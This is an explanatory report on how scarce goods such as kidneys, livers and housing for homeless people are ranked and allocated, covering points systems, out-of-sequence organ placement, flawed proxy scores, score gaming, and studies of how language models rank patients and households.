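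Several rules set the order, and they serve different values.

| Part of the ranking | Effect | Value behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | One point a year, counted from the start of dialysis or from when kidney function falls to a set level | Fairness to those who have waited |
| Tissue match | Up to two points | Transplants that last longer |
| Antibodies against most donors | Up to about 202 points | A fair chance for people whom few kidneys suit |
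| Expected survival and donor quality | The fifth of patients likely to live longest get priority for the best fifth of kidneys | More years of use from each kidney |
| Past living donation | Four points | Gratitude |
| Distance | Priority for patients near the donor | Less time on ice |

A patient who would react to almost every donor gets as many points as someone would earn by waiting two centuries. Sam would come ahead of Ruth for the best kidneys because he is likely to live longer after a transplant. He may not gain the most from it, though, because the calculation ignores how long each patient would live without one. This way of ranking patients is closer to the principle Das found in elite schools, which choose whoever will be best off afterwards.

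Other countries weigh the same facts differently. Eurotransplant shares organs among several European countries, and *The ETKidney simulator* (2025) lists the points it gives patients waiting for a kidney. A patient gets 33.33 points for each year of dialysis, plus 400 points for tissue matching, less 66.66 for each mismatched marker, so one mismatch cancels out two years of dialysis.

Suppose a kidney of average quality has two mismatches with Ruth and four with Sam, and the two patients are otherwise alike. Under Eurotransplant's formula, Ruth gets 67 points for dialysis and 267 for her match, or about 333. Sam gets 167 and 133, or 300, so Ruth comes first. Under the American rules, Ruth gets at most four points, two for waiting and up to two for her match, so Sam's five years on dialysis put him ahead.

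Eurotransplant also gives points to patients in countries that have sent out more kidneys than they have received. Those points don't measure a patient's need, but they help keep every country in the pool, like the points system for American hospitals described in the section on kidney exchange.

### The plan for a single formula

The American list sorts patients into classes before it counts most points, which creates sharp boundaries. A patient who just makes the top fifth for expected survival gets priority for the best kidneys, while one who just misses it gets none. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules, has planned to replace the classes with a single sum:

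score = w₁ × urgency + w₂ × expected outcome + w₃ × biology + w₄ × access + w₅ × efficiency.

Each w is a weight. Biology covers traits that make a suitable kidney hard to find, and access covers groups such as children. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* lists one advantage as letting people see how much each part counts. They could then argue about how much a year of waiting should count relative to a year of expected life, a trade-off that the present classes partly hide.

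To choose the weights, the OPTN showed volunteers pairs of attributes and asked which mattered more, according to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). Anyone could take part, so the answers may not represent the public. It is also hard to say how much urgency should count without knowing who would gain or lose. Some researchers now ask people to compare the likely results of whole policies instead.

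In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, paused new work on the kidney formula (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*, 2025). Too many organs were going to patients out of order under the existing rules, and HRSA wanted the OPTN to deal with that first. In *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, Lynch (2025) said the main reason for the pause was that the OPTN had too little money to do everything at once. He said work could resume after the OPTN submitted plans to stop departures from the order of the lung list and to monitor the next organ to use the formula.

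HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) still described the pause as in force in January 2026. A single formula has been used to allocate lungs since 2023, and *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. OPTN (2026) held a public consultation on the lung formula from 20 May to 3 July.

### Skipping the list

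If a procurement organisation thinks a kidney may go to waste, it can stop working down the list and offer the kidney to a hospital likely to accept it. The hospital may then give the kidney to any of its patients. Hospitals that the organisation skips may never learn that the kidney was available.

Out-of-sequence placement used to be rare. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* counts 340 kidneys placed this way in 2020, or 2.3 per cent of transplants from deceased donors. Yu and colleagues count 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 per cent. The two studies use somewhat different definitions, but this explains little of the rise, because Yu and colleagues' own figure for 2020 is 328.

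Supporters of the practice point out that a kidney deteriorates on ice while hospitals consider it. Ashlagi and Roth explain in *Out of Sequence Offers* (2026) that some kidneys go through hundreds or thousands of offers. Early refusals also help predict which kidneys will go unused. About 28 per cent normally do, but this rises to 88 per cent if five hospitals each turn a kidney down for several patients at once before surgeons have removed it. Offering such a kidney quickly to a willing hospital could save it.

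However, the share of kidneys that hospitals used did not noticeably rise between 2020 and 2023, while out-of-sequence transplants increased more than eightfold. The practice may still have saved some kidneys, because procurement organisations were also recovering more kidneys of doubtful quality, and more might have been wasted without the faster offers. But 41 per cent of the kidneys placed out of sequence were in the better half for quality, and those should have been easier to place.

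Yu and colleagues found a better test in 4,313 donors who each gave one kidney through the list and one out of sequence. Because both kidneys came from the same person, differences between donors can't explain why only one was placed out of sequence. In 2020, procurement organisations typically began skipping patients at number 393 on the list for the out-of-sequence kidney. In 2024, they typically began at number 28, though a common definition of a hard-to-place kidney requires at least 100 refusals.

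The paired kidneys weren't quite identical, and their recipients differed too. The kidneys placed out of sequence were more often right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant. That could explain some of the departures from the sequence, but hardly a 17-fold increase in four years.

| Kidneys from the same donors, 2020–24 | Placed through the list | Placed out of sequence |
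|---|---|---|
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White recipients | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipients who had not yet started dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis among the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Median hours on ice | 19.4 | 24.1 |

The list favours long waits by design, so departing from it tends to help people who have waited less. The gaps in race and insurance are harder to justify. Recipients and their new kidneys survived about equally well in both groups, so passing over patients on the list brought no clear gain in survival. Yu adds in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026) that regular relationships between particular procurement organisations and hospitals may influence who gets these offers.

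Ashlagi and Roth propose keeping the speed but removing the private choice. Software would produce a new list after each refusal, using what that refusal revealed about the kidney. It could also offer a doubtful kidney to several hospitals at once and give it to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepts. Britain already does something similar, but it has only 12 transplant centres, compared with more than 200 in America. The OPTN board discussed simultaneous offers in January (OPTN, 2026).

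Any fast route needs a test for which kidneys qualify, and the test has to use recorded facts. One proposal would have counted any kidney as hard to place after six hours on ice. According to OPTN (2025), a committee objected that existing records don't reliably show how long a kidney had been on ice when it was first offered out of order. By April 2026 the OPTN had drafted new criteria, and early data showed fewer departures from the list since 2025 (OPTN, 2026). Closer oversight alone may have caused the drop.

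### Scores aimed at the wrong target

A list can favour the wrong people even when everyone follows it, because the score may measure the wrong thing. Until recently, American laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that raised the result by about 16 per cent for Black patients. Adults can start building up waiting time for a transplant before dialysis once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If the equation gave 18 for a white patient, it gave about 21 for a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex, so only the white patient could start waiting.

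The OPTN banned the adjustment in 2022 and then told hospitals to restore the lost time to Black patients already on the list. ConsultantLive, covering a 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues, reports that transplants increased for Black patients and did not fall for other groups. But restoring time helps only patients who reach the list, and one doctor quoted in the article considers getting patients onto it the remaining challenge.

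Britain's liver transplant score has a less obvious flaw. Since 2018 the National Health Service has used the Transplant Benefit Score for many adult patients. It estimates how much longer each would live with a new liver than without one, to find who would gain most, but it counts only the next five years.

A score that counts only the next five years can give a liver to the patient who would gain less from it. For example, a woman of 28 might live for 3.5 of those years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, so her score is 1.2 years. A man of 62 might live for 1.5 years without a transplant and 4.2 with one, so his score is 2.7 and he gets the liver. Over a lifetime, though, she might gain 30 years and he might gain 10. Doctors can predict survival over five years more reliably than over thirty, which is a reason for the limit, but it leaves out most of the life that young patients stand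 to gain. The score was still in use in late 2024, when the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and colleagues criticised it on these grounds.

In the best-known case, from American health insurance, hospitals used a commercial algorithm to decide which patients should get extra care. The algorithm treated predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that this put Black patients at a disadvantage, because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Ranking patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

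The algorithm predicted costs well, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Housing records can mislead in the same way. The California Policy Lab predicted homelessness among Los Angeles County residents from their contact with public services. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that few homeless people use county services, so the records probably miss many of the people the model was meant to identify.

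A score can also predict the right outcome using facts that shouldn't affect who gets the good. ConsultantLive describes a new score, based on 147,307 patients, that predicts the risk of dying on the kidney waiting list. Its ten inputs include ethnicity and type of insurance, which may improve a forecast that doctors use to plan care. If the same score ranked patients for kidneys, a change in type of insurance could change a patient's place in line.

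### A questionnaire for homeless households

Many American cities have ranked homeless people with the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which uses records from St. Louis, describes a 35-question version for single adults. A score of 0 to 3 means low priority, 4 to 7 medium and 8 or more high, so one answer can move somebody from medium to high priority.

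In Los Angeles, a score of 8 to 17 on a questionnaire made a person a priority for permanent housing with caseworker support. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), the city's housing authority found that white clients tended to score higher than others and that the score didn't accurately measure people's vulnerability. The questionnaire relies heavily on what people tell an interviewer, often a stranger, about their health, drug use and contact with the police. Someone who distrusts the interviewer may leave out the facts that would earn points.

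Los Angeles responded by using the score only to decide who was eligible, and researchers developed a revised questionnaire. A threshold stops small scoring errors from reordering people well above it, but people near the cutoff of 8 are no better protected from those errors than before.

Even an accurate vulnerability score would identify only who is worst off. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) instead uses Los Angeles records to estimate how much each kind of housing help would improve a person's chances of leaving homelessness. For each kind of help, it takes the person's expected result and subtracts an amount that reflects what somebody else could have gained from that help. It then places the person on the waiting list for the kind of help with the highest remainder.

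Suppose a city adds people to the list for supported housing only if the housing would raise their chance of staying housed by at least 30 percentage points. It would raise Lou's chance from 10 to 30 per cent and Mei's from 40 to 80 per cent, so only Mei joins the list, even though Lou is more vulnerable. The city might reasonably reject that result and house Lou anyway, but it should then say that it is helping the worst off, not that Lou will benefit most.

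The method can also limit racial gaps with little loss in overall results. The limits can apply to who receives housing or to outcomes afterwards. The choice matters in Los Angeles, where racial groups received housing at equal rates but Black residents of supported housing returned to homelessness more often. One weakness of the method is that its estimates come from past placements. If caseworkers gave supported housing to people who seemed ready for it and didn't record why, the estimates will overstate how well the housing works.

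### When prediction is worth its cost

A city can send help to its poorest neighbourhoods instead of scoring individuals. Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt compared the two approaches in 2024. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), individual prediction does better in their model only if inequality between neighbourhoods is low and the budget is high.

Suppose a city has 100 households in the east and 100 in the west, and 90 of the 200 will lose their homes without a grant. Using a model to predict which ones costs as much as ten grants, and 90 per cent of the households it selects are at risk. The city could instead hand out grants at random in the needier neighbourhood.

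| Households at risk | Budget in grants | At-risk households helped by neighbourhood | At-risk households helped by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in the east, 10 in the west | 50 | 40 | 36 |
| 45 in each | 50 | 22.5 | 36 |
| 80 in the east, 10 in the west | 100 | 80 | 81 |

If most of the need is in one neighbourhood, almost any household there is a good choice, and the prediction isn't worth the ten grants it costs. That fixed cost matters less when the budget is larger. The neighbourhood rule also doesn't require people to hand over personal data. However, it gives nothing to the ten at-risk households in the west, and counting successes doesn't capture that unfairness.

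A later paper, *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), compares the value of a more accurate model with that of the capacity to screen more people. Suppose an office visits 100 households and 60 turn out to be among the worst off. A better model might raise that to 66. If another caseworker could visit 20 more households and half of those were among the worst off, the office would reach 70 of the worst-off households. The better choice depends on what each option costs, so an office should price both before it buys software.

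Predictions also improve as an office watches people for longer, but some people can't wait. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) finds that delay can do more harm than good when risks are very unequal or the budget is large. Suppose that 16 of 100 tenants will be evicted this year without help, and the office can afford to help ten. Using a rough model today, it would reach six of the 16. If it waited a month for a perfect model, it could save only four if 12 evictions happened in that month, but ten if only four did.

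*Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026) calculates how much an office learns from the wait. The office learns only the average risk by watching who drops out in the first period. Each further period reveals two more *moments*, which are summary figures such as how widely risks vary and how lopsided their distribution is. But the people who drop out are mostly those at highest risk, so by the time the office can rank people well, it is too late to help many of them.

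### Gaming the score

When a good is valuable, people have a reason to fake the scores that decide who gets it. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) cites parents who gave false addresses to get their children into popular schools and doctors who manipulated patients' places on transplant lists. After a scandal over manipulated liver allocation in Germany, organ donation fell by 20 to 40 per cent, so patients who had no part in the fraud were harmed too.

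A sharp cutoff makes faking especially tempting, since a few points can decide whether an applicant gets the good. Suppose a housing office wants to give a flat to everyone whose true score is at least 50. Each faked point brings effort, worry and a risk of penalty that together cancel out 5 per cent of what the flat is worth to the applicant. Anyone with a true score above 30 but below 50 will then fake their way to 50, because the flat is worth more to them than the trouble of faking.

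The office could set the cutoff at 70 in the expectation that people will cheat. Everyone with a true score between 50 and 70 would then inflate it to 70, and the flats would go to exactly the right people. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) finds that the best rule may involve false scores if the designer cares only about who gets the good. But someone with a true score of 51 would have to spend almost the flat's whole value on cheating, and an honest person with a score of 65 would get nothing.

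Perez-Richet and Skreta instead make the chance of a flat rise gradually. A rule gives nobody a reason to cheat if, for any true score and any higher score,

chance at the higher score − chance at the true score ≤ cost of faking the difference.

Here the chance of getting the flat can rise by 5 percentage points for each additional point of score, from 0% at a score of 40 to 100% at 60. The table shows what applicants gain under each rule, as a percentage of the flat's value, after subtracting the cost of any cheating that benefits them overall.

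| True score | Cutoff at 50 | Cutoff at 70 | Chance rising from 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| 55 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 65 | 100 | 75 | 100 |

The gradual rule makes mistakes, since the person with a score of 45 sometimes gets a flat and the person with 55 sometimes doesn't. But nobody is worse off than with the cutoff at 70. If most of the effort and expense of cheating comes at the start, such as in finding someone to forge the first document, the chance of getting a flat can rise more steeply near 50, and the rule makes fewer mistakes. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the gradual rule is the best overall when the designer gives enough weight to applicants' welfare or to the wider harm from cheating.

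The result is a lottery near the cutoff, as Jain and colleagues also recommended, but here it is meant to remove the reward for lying. It works only if the designer knows roughly what lying costs. If AI tools halved the cost of producing convincing false evidence, an applicant's chance of receiving the good would have to rise over twice as wide a range of scores, from 30 to 70, to keep applicants honest. Checking documents at their source may then be a better investment than refining the score.

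### People who never reach the list

Patients have to complete an evaluation before they can join the kidney list. According to the National Academies, this involves blood tests and other diagnostic tests, a mental health assessment and a review of their medical history. Some people are too ill for surgery, but others may struggle to get through the appointments. In the United States, waiting time is counted from the start of dialysis, even for patients who finish the evaluation late, but this doesn't help those who never finish it.

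Hospitals also differ in whom they accept. A kidney specialist quoted in ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026) says that a patient refused at one hospital can sometimes get a transplant through another, and that how quickly patients get one varies about 16-fold between centres. In comments from March 2026, the American Society of Nephrology suggests that some hospitals turn down usable kidneys partly because regulators judge programmes by survival rates, which are already above 90 per cent. The society says a few bad results can therefore threaten a hospital's standing, even if its patients would be better off taking the risk.

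Being on a transplant waiting list doesn't guarantee offers. HRSA (2025) found more than 700 active registrations, at 16 transplant centres, that were set to accept only donors aged 98 or 99. Those patients appeared to be waiting for an organ, but almost no donor could have matched them. An administrator could catch such cases by checking how many of the past year's organs each person on the list could have been offered.

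## How do language models share out scarce goods?

A hospital or housing office could describe its applicants to a language model and ask who should come first, instead of scoring them with a written formula as in the last section. Researchers have tried this with invented kidney patients and the records of real homeless households. They generally gave the models no points list, leaving each model to determine which facts mattered and how much.

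### Choosing between two kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and compared their answers with people's to the same questions. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The study first appeared in 2025, and newer models have since superseded all nine.

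In the first test, the patients differed in age, in how much they drank before diagnosis or in how many dependents they had. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. The models generally agreed with most people that the kidney should go to the younger patient or the lighter drinker, but they matched people's choices less reliably when the patients differed in dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the one with fewer.

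The models' answers also varied much less than people's. About 17 per cent of people's answers went against the more popular choice, while for the eight models with published figures, 0.2 to 6 per cent of answers went against the model's own usual choice. These figures measure how consistently each model chose, not whether it agreed with people. Suppose 70 per cent of doctors would choose one patient and 30 per cent the other. If every hospital used a model that always made the majority choice, patients of the second kind would never get a kidney in such cases.

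Another test used eight kinds of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 people who chose between these patients usually put age first, but they sometimes chose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had worse health. DeepSeek's two models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the rare drinker over the heavy one.

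These priorities could depend on how the researchers asked. When they asked each question in a new conversation instead of asking them all in one, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. A hospital could therefore accidentally change its allocation policy by changing how its software sends the questions.

Models and people agreed most about who should get a transplant when one patient had the advantage in every respect. More than 90 per cent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When each patient had some advantages, most models often went against the majority. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time on the waiting list.

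Dickerson and colleagues also repeated the 14 questions with the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most kinds of case, but the models rarely did. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

### Training models on people's choices

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on examples of the answers you want. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 kidney decisions, 30 from each of 132 people. They then measured how often each model correctly predicted each person's choices in ten more decisions. For comparison, they trained a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases using a short series of yes-or-no questions.

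| Correct predictions | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin flip, before | With a coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Fine-tuning helped every model, but the best one did only about as well as the decision tree. An office that wants to reproduce its past decisions may therefore get similar results from a small program whose steps its staff can read.

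The models also began to flip coins after fine-tuning, which none of them had done before. But more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

Models did less well when they were given examples instead of being retrained. Dickerson and colleagues showed larger models 20 of a person's decisions and asked them to predict the next 20. With only two options, none of the models got more than 65 per cent right, and several did worse than they had without the examples. A decision tree trained on the same 20 decisions got 77 per cent right.

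### When only blame separates the patients

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested whether models penalise patients for their past behaviour. It compared 19 versions of 12 models, because seven were tested both with and without *reasoning* (working through a problem in writing before answering). The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from the first half of 2026 and since superseded by stronger models.

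In the main test, Patient A had no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. B had since stopped, and a doctor expected both patients to recover equally well and live equally long. The model could give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide randomly. The ratings in the table are on a scale of 1 to 5 and come from a related set of cases, including some in which B had not stopped.

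| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| B is responsible for the kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| B is responsible for missing the transplant | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |
| Gave the kidney to A | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

The models with reasoning judged responsibility almost exactly as people did, but they rarely acted on it. Across all 19 versions, 83 per cent of answers were to decide randomly. The models also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9. Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always gave the kidney to A, and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave it to B about a fifth of the time.

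Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning or explanations of five models in cases where the model had called B highly responsible but still decided randomly. In 97 per cent of these cases, the model acknowledged B's responsibility and then gave fairness as a reason to set it aside. This suggests that the models had not overlooked B's responsibility. However, the researchers sorted the texts mainly by keyword, and the reason a model gives may not be what caused its answer.

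Whether B could have known about the danger affected the models' choices much more than people's judgements. The models gave the kidney to A 24 per cent of the time when B knew the risk, but only 7.5 per cent of the time when B had no easy way of finding out. People's ratings of B's responsibility barely changed.

A few models also treated factors that contributed to an illness differently from factors that made its treatment riskier. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 always decided randomly when smoking had contributed to kidney disease or lung cancer. For hip replacements, where smoking hadn't caused the problem but made infection after surgery more likely, it chose the non-smoker 85 per cent of the time.

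### Why older models rarely flipped a coin

The older models almost never left the decision to chance, while the newer ones usually did. The wording of the random option explains little of this difference. When Hosseini and colleagues changed it from "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" for five of the models, its use fell only from 79 to 74 per cent.

The differences between the two studies' cases probably explain much more. In the earlier study, the patients differed in ways that many people consider relevant, such as age. Even when they differed only in drinking, the prompts didn't state that both would do equally well after surgery, so a model might have predicted that the heavier drinker would benefit less. The later study removed that reason for choosing A. Older models also seem to have sometimes treated patients who differed only in blame as tied. When Dickerson and colleagues asked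 each question in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two of the cases where only drinking differed. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so in one.

It is harder to tell how much the newer models contributed, because neither study asked them the old questions. Llama 3.3 is the only model in both studies. In the later study, reasoning made random choices somewhat more common. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the kidney to A in 33 per cent of cases without reasoning and 2 per cent with it. In the test of written explanations, the two most capable models decided randomly 98 per cent of the time and the three smaller ones 72 per cent. Most of that gap comes from GPT-5.4-mini, which did so 41 per cent of the time, while the other two small models were close to 90 per cent.

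The format of the conversation affected the results of both studies, in opposite directions. Asking each question separately made a few of the older models slightly more likely to flip a coin, but it cut the newer models' share of random choices from 83 to 64 per cent. This may be because a model in a long conversation tends to repeat the kind of answer it has already given. An office should therefore test a model in the same format it plans to use.

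### Is it a fault to disagree with most people?

Hosseini and colleagues don't call the models' answers wrong, because there is no consensus that blame should affect who gets treatment. Almost a third of the people surveyed didn't give the kidney to A either, and most of them came from Western, educated populations. The American kidney waiting list gives no points for past healthy living. On Broome's account of fairness, if blame doesn't weaken a patient's claim, A and B have equal claims and should have equal chances. It is also hard to fault the models for assigning less blame to people who couldn't have known the risk.

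The gap could still mislead doctors. If a model's answer states that B is responsible, a doctor may expect its recommendation to reflect that and not notice that the recommendation follows a different principle. If a health service had decided after public debate that behaviour should count, a model that drew lots instead would violate that decision. Conversely, if the rules forbid any penalty for past behaviour, a model that matched the survey respondents' choices would break them about two-thirds of the time.

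Whether the model is at fault therefore depends on the policy it is supposed to follow. A survey can inform the people who set that policy, but a majority of respondents has no authority to set it.

### Ranking real homeless households

Real applicants' files are longer and less complete than the short descriptions of invented patients. Pokharel and colleagues used questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought help with homelessness in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To keep the records confidential, they used only models that could run on their own computers. They chose Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek LLM 7B, two small models that much stronger ones have since superseded.

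The models compared two households at a time, without seeing the whole list, and chose which should get the more intensive help. They did this for about 40 per cent of all possible pairs. Software then combined the choices into a ranking, giving a household more credit for being chosen over others that were often chosen themselves.

Pokharel and colleagues did this twice with each model. The table shows how closely the rankings matched, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The official score comes from the VI-SPDAT questionnaires. Cells with two numbers show the first and second runs.

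| Rankings compared | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's two runs | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's two runs | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and the official score | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and the official score | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

The models agreed no better with a second official score, based on medical frailty (correlations from −0.03 to 0.16). Disagreement with the official scores doesn't by itself show that the models ranked families badly, because the questionnaire has serious faults. The disagreement between runs is a worse problem, because a family could be near the top of the list in one run and far down it in the next with no change to its file.

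The models also seemed to use different facts each time. Living in a car moved families in opposite directions in Llama's first and second rankings. Unanswered questions were often among the strongest influences on the rankings, so a household's place could depend on what an interviewer had failed to write down.

Pokharel and colleagues then checked whether the rankings could predict which households caseworkers had placed in intensive programmes. They measured how often a household that got such help ranked above one that didn't, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For single adults, the figure was about 69 per cent for the official score, 62 per cent for Llama and 52 per cent for DeepSeek. For families and young people, it was between 51 and 57 per cent for every ranking. This is a weak test of judgement, since placements also depend on which homes are free at the time, but the results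 gave no sign that the models had the caseworkers' expertise.

Larger models were more consistent on a simpler task. Eight models that have since been superseded, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose which of two households should get long-term housing. The ten pairs of households came from an earlier experiment with 458 people. A model usually gave the same answer each time it saw the same pair, but it followed no clear principle across pairs. It might favour the household more likely to become homeless again in one pair and the less likely one in another. People in the earlier experiment had chosen in much the same way.

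When the models were given only forecasts of that risk, each followed a consistent principle. Seven favoured the household with the better prospects, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the more vulnerable one. An office that switched models could therefore reverse its policy without anyone deciding to.

### Judgements that run in circles

A model can also contradict itself within a single run. Suppose it puts Ana ahead of Bill, Bill ahead of Cleo and Cleo ahead of Ana. No ranking can match all three answers, so whatever order the software produces will be partly arbitrary. *Can LLMs Rank?* measures this with a statistic from 1940:

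consistency coefficient = 1 − circles observed ÷ most circles possible.

The score is 1 minus the number of circles divided by the most possible, so a score of 1 means no contradictions. For n households, the most possible is n(n² − 4) ÷ 24 if n is even and n(n² − 1) ÷ 24 if n is odd. With ten households this is 40, so a model that produces 8 circles scores 1 − 8/40, or 0.8. Ten households form 120 groups of three, and a judge who tossed a coin for every comparison would produce circles in a quarter of them on average. Those 30 circles would give a score of 0.25, so a model that scores between 0 and 0.25 does worse than the average from guessing.

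An office can calculate the coefficient without knowing the right order. If every pair has been compared, it only needs the number of comparisons that each household won, w:

circles = n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6 − the sum of w(w − 1) ÷ 2 over all households.

A ranking with a high coefficient can still change the next time the judge is asked. Suppose a judge shuffles the files every morning and answers all day according to that order. The answers never contradict each other, so the coefficient is 1, but each day's ranking is unrelated to the last. Conversely, a judge who gave the same circular answers every day would produce a stable ranking with a low coefficient.

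Real models can differ in the same way. *Can LLMs Rank?* tested three small models on four datasets drawn from the St. Louis records and emergency patients. Llama 3 8B had the highest consistency coefficient, and so the fewest circles, on all four. Qwen2.5 7B produced the most stable rankings on all four but had the lowest coefficient on three. Newer models have superseded all three, but an office would still need to check for both circles and stability.

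Extra comparisons improve stability because random errors partly cancel out. In a simulation with the coefficient fixed at 0.5, the correlation between runs was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100. Extra comparisons don't make the judgements less circular.

With the real records, the rate of circles also stayed roughly constant as the lists grew. If the models had made mistakes only on close pairs, circles should have become rarer, because most pairs in a long list are far apart and easy to judge. The steady rate suggests that they also misjudged pairs that should have been easy.

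The paper recommends a trial with about 30 households, which takes 435 comparisons. More comparisons are unlikely to help if the coefficient is low, but they should help if it is high and the rankings are unstable. This advice makes sense when the model judges each pair separately. If it judged all the pairs in one conversation, it might settle on an arbitrary order and stick to it.

Neither check can detect a consistent bias. A model that ranked households alphabetically would get perfect marks on both.

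### Dividing several goods at once

Pokharel and colleagues describe a study in which Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna asked models to act as a neutral third party and divide goods among several people. The people valued the goods differently, and money was sometimes available to even out the shares. The models could sometimes meet a single standard of fairness, such as envy-freeness, but they often chose different divisions from the ones people preferred. The models' choices also changed with the wording of the question and the character the researchers asked them to play.

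### What the tests leave out

These experiments mainly test one of the administrator's four tasks, judging individual claims, and the models get no guidance on how to do it. The kidney cases also involve setting weights, because the models had to decide how much age should matter relative to drinking. The newer models were in effect also choosing a mechanism when they preferred a random choice to a ranking.

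None of the experiments tests whether a model can run a fixed rule, something ordinary software can already do. Ordinary software should also draw any lots, because a model that answers "decide randomly" hasn't drawn a name, and Dickerson and colleagues cite several studies in which language models failed to make properly random choices.

The experiments also provide little evidence about narrower judgements that an office might reasonably give to a model. For example, the office could ask whether a landlord's letter requires a family to leave within 28 days, rather than which family is more vulnerable, and then assign points for the answer under a written policy. Such a question usually has a right answer, so the office could test the model by asking it about several hundred old letters, more than once each, and comparing its answers with what caseworkers had confirmed.

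## How can a fairness choice be written as a rule?

An office that wants software to apply its policy must first write the policy down precisely. "Give flats to those who need them most" is too vague, because two clerks could follow it in good faith and house different families. A complete *specification* settles every choice that could change who gets the good, so anyone who applies it to the same files with the same random numbers gets the same result.

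| Part | What the office has to settle | Example for flats |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who may apply, and on what date they must qualify | Two years' residence by the closing date |
| Claims | Which facts count, what proves them, and what happens if one is missing | A court order to leave within 28 days |
| Order or weights | How the facts combine | Five points for the court order, one for each year of waiting |
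| Reserves | How many units to hold for a group, when to fill them, and who gets any left over | Three flats for wheelchair users, filled last |
| Ties | How to choose between equal claims | One random number per household, drawn once |
| Refusals | What an applicant loses by saying no, and who gets the next offer | One free refusal, then the ordinary list |
| Exceptions | Who may depart from the rule, and on what grounds | Two named officials, in writing, for danger to life |

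### Three ways to combine claims

A *strict priority order* ranks applicants on one fact and uses the next only to break ties. A *weighted score* adds the facts together, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. An *objective with constraints* picks the set of winners with the highest total of something, such as urgency, among the sets that meet certain conditions.

These forms can choose different people even if the office cares about the same two facts. Suppose four people want two flats.

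| Applicant | Urgency (0 to 10) | Years waiting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wes | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Yara | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Zack | 2 | 7 | 9 |

A strict order that puts urgency first houses Vera and Wes. A score that counts a year of waiting the same as a point of urgency houses Yara and Vera. If the office maximises total urgency but must give one flat to someone who has waited at least six years, it houses Vera and Zack.

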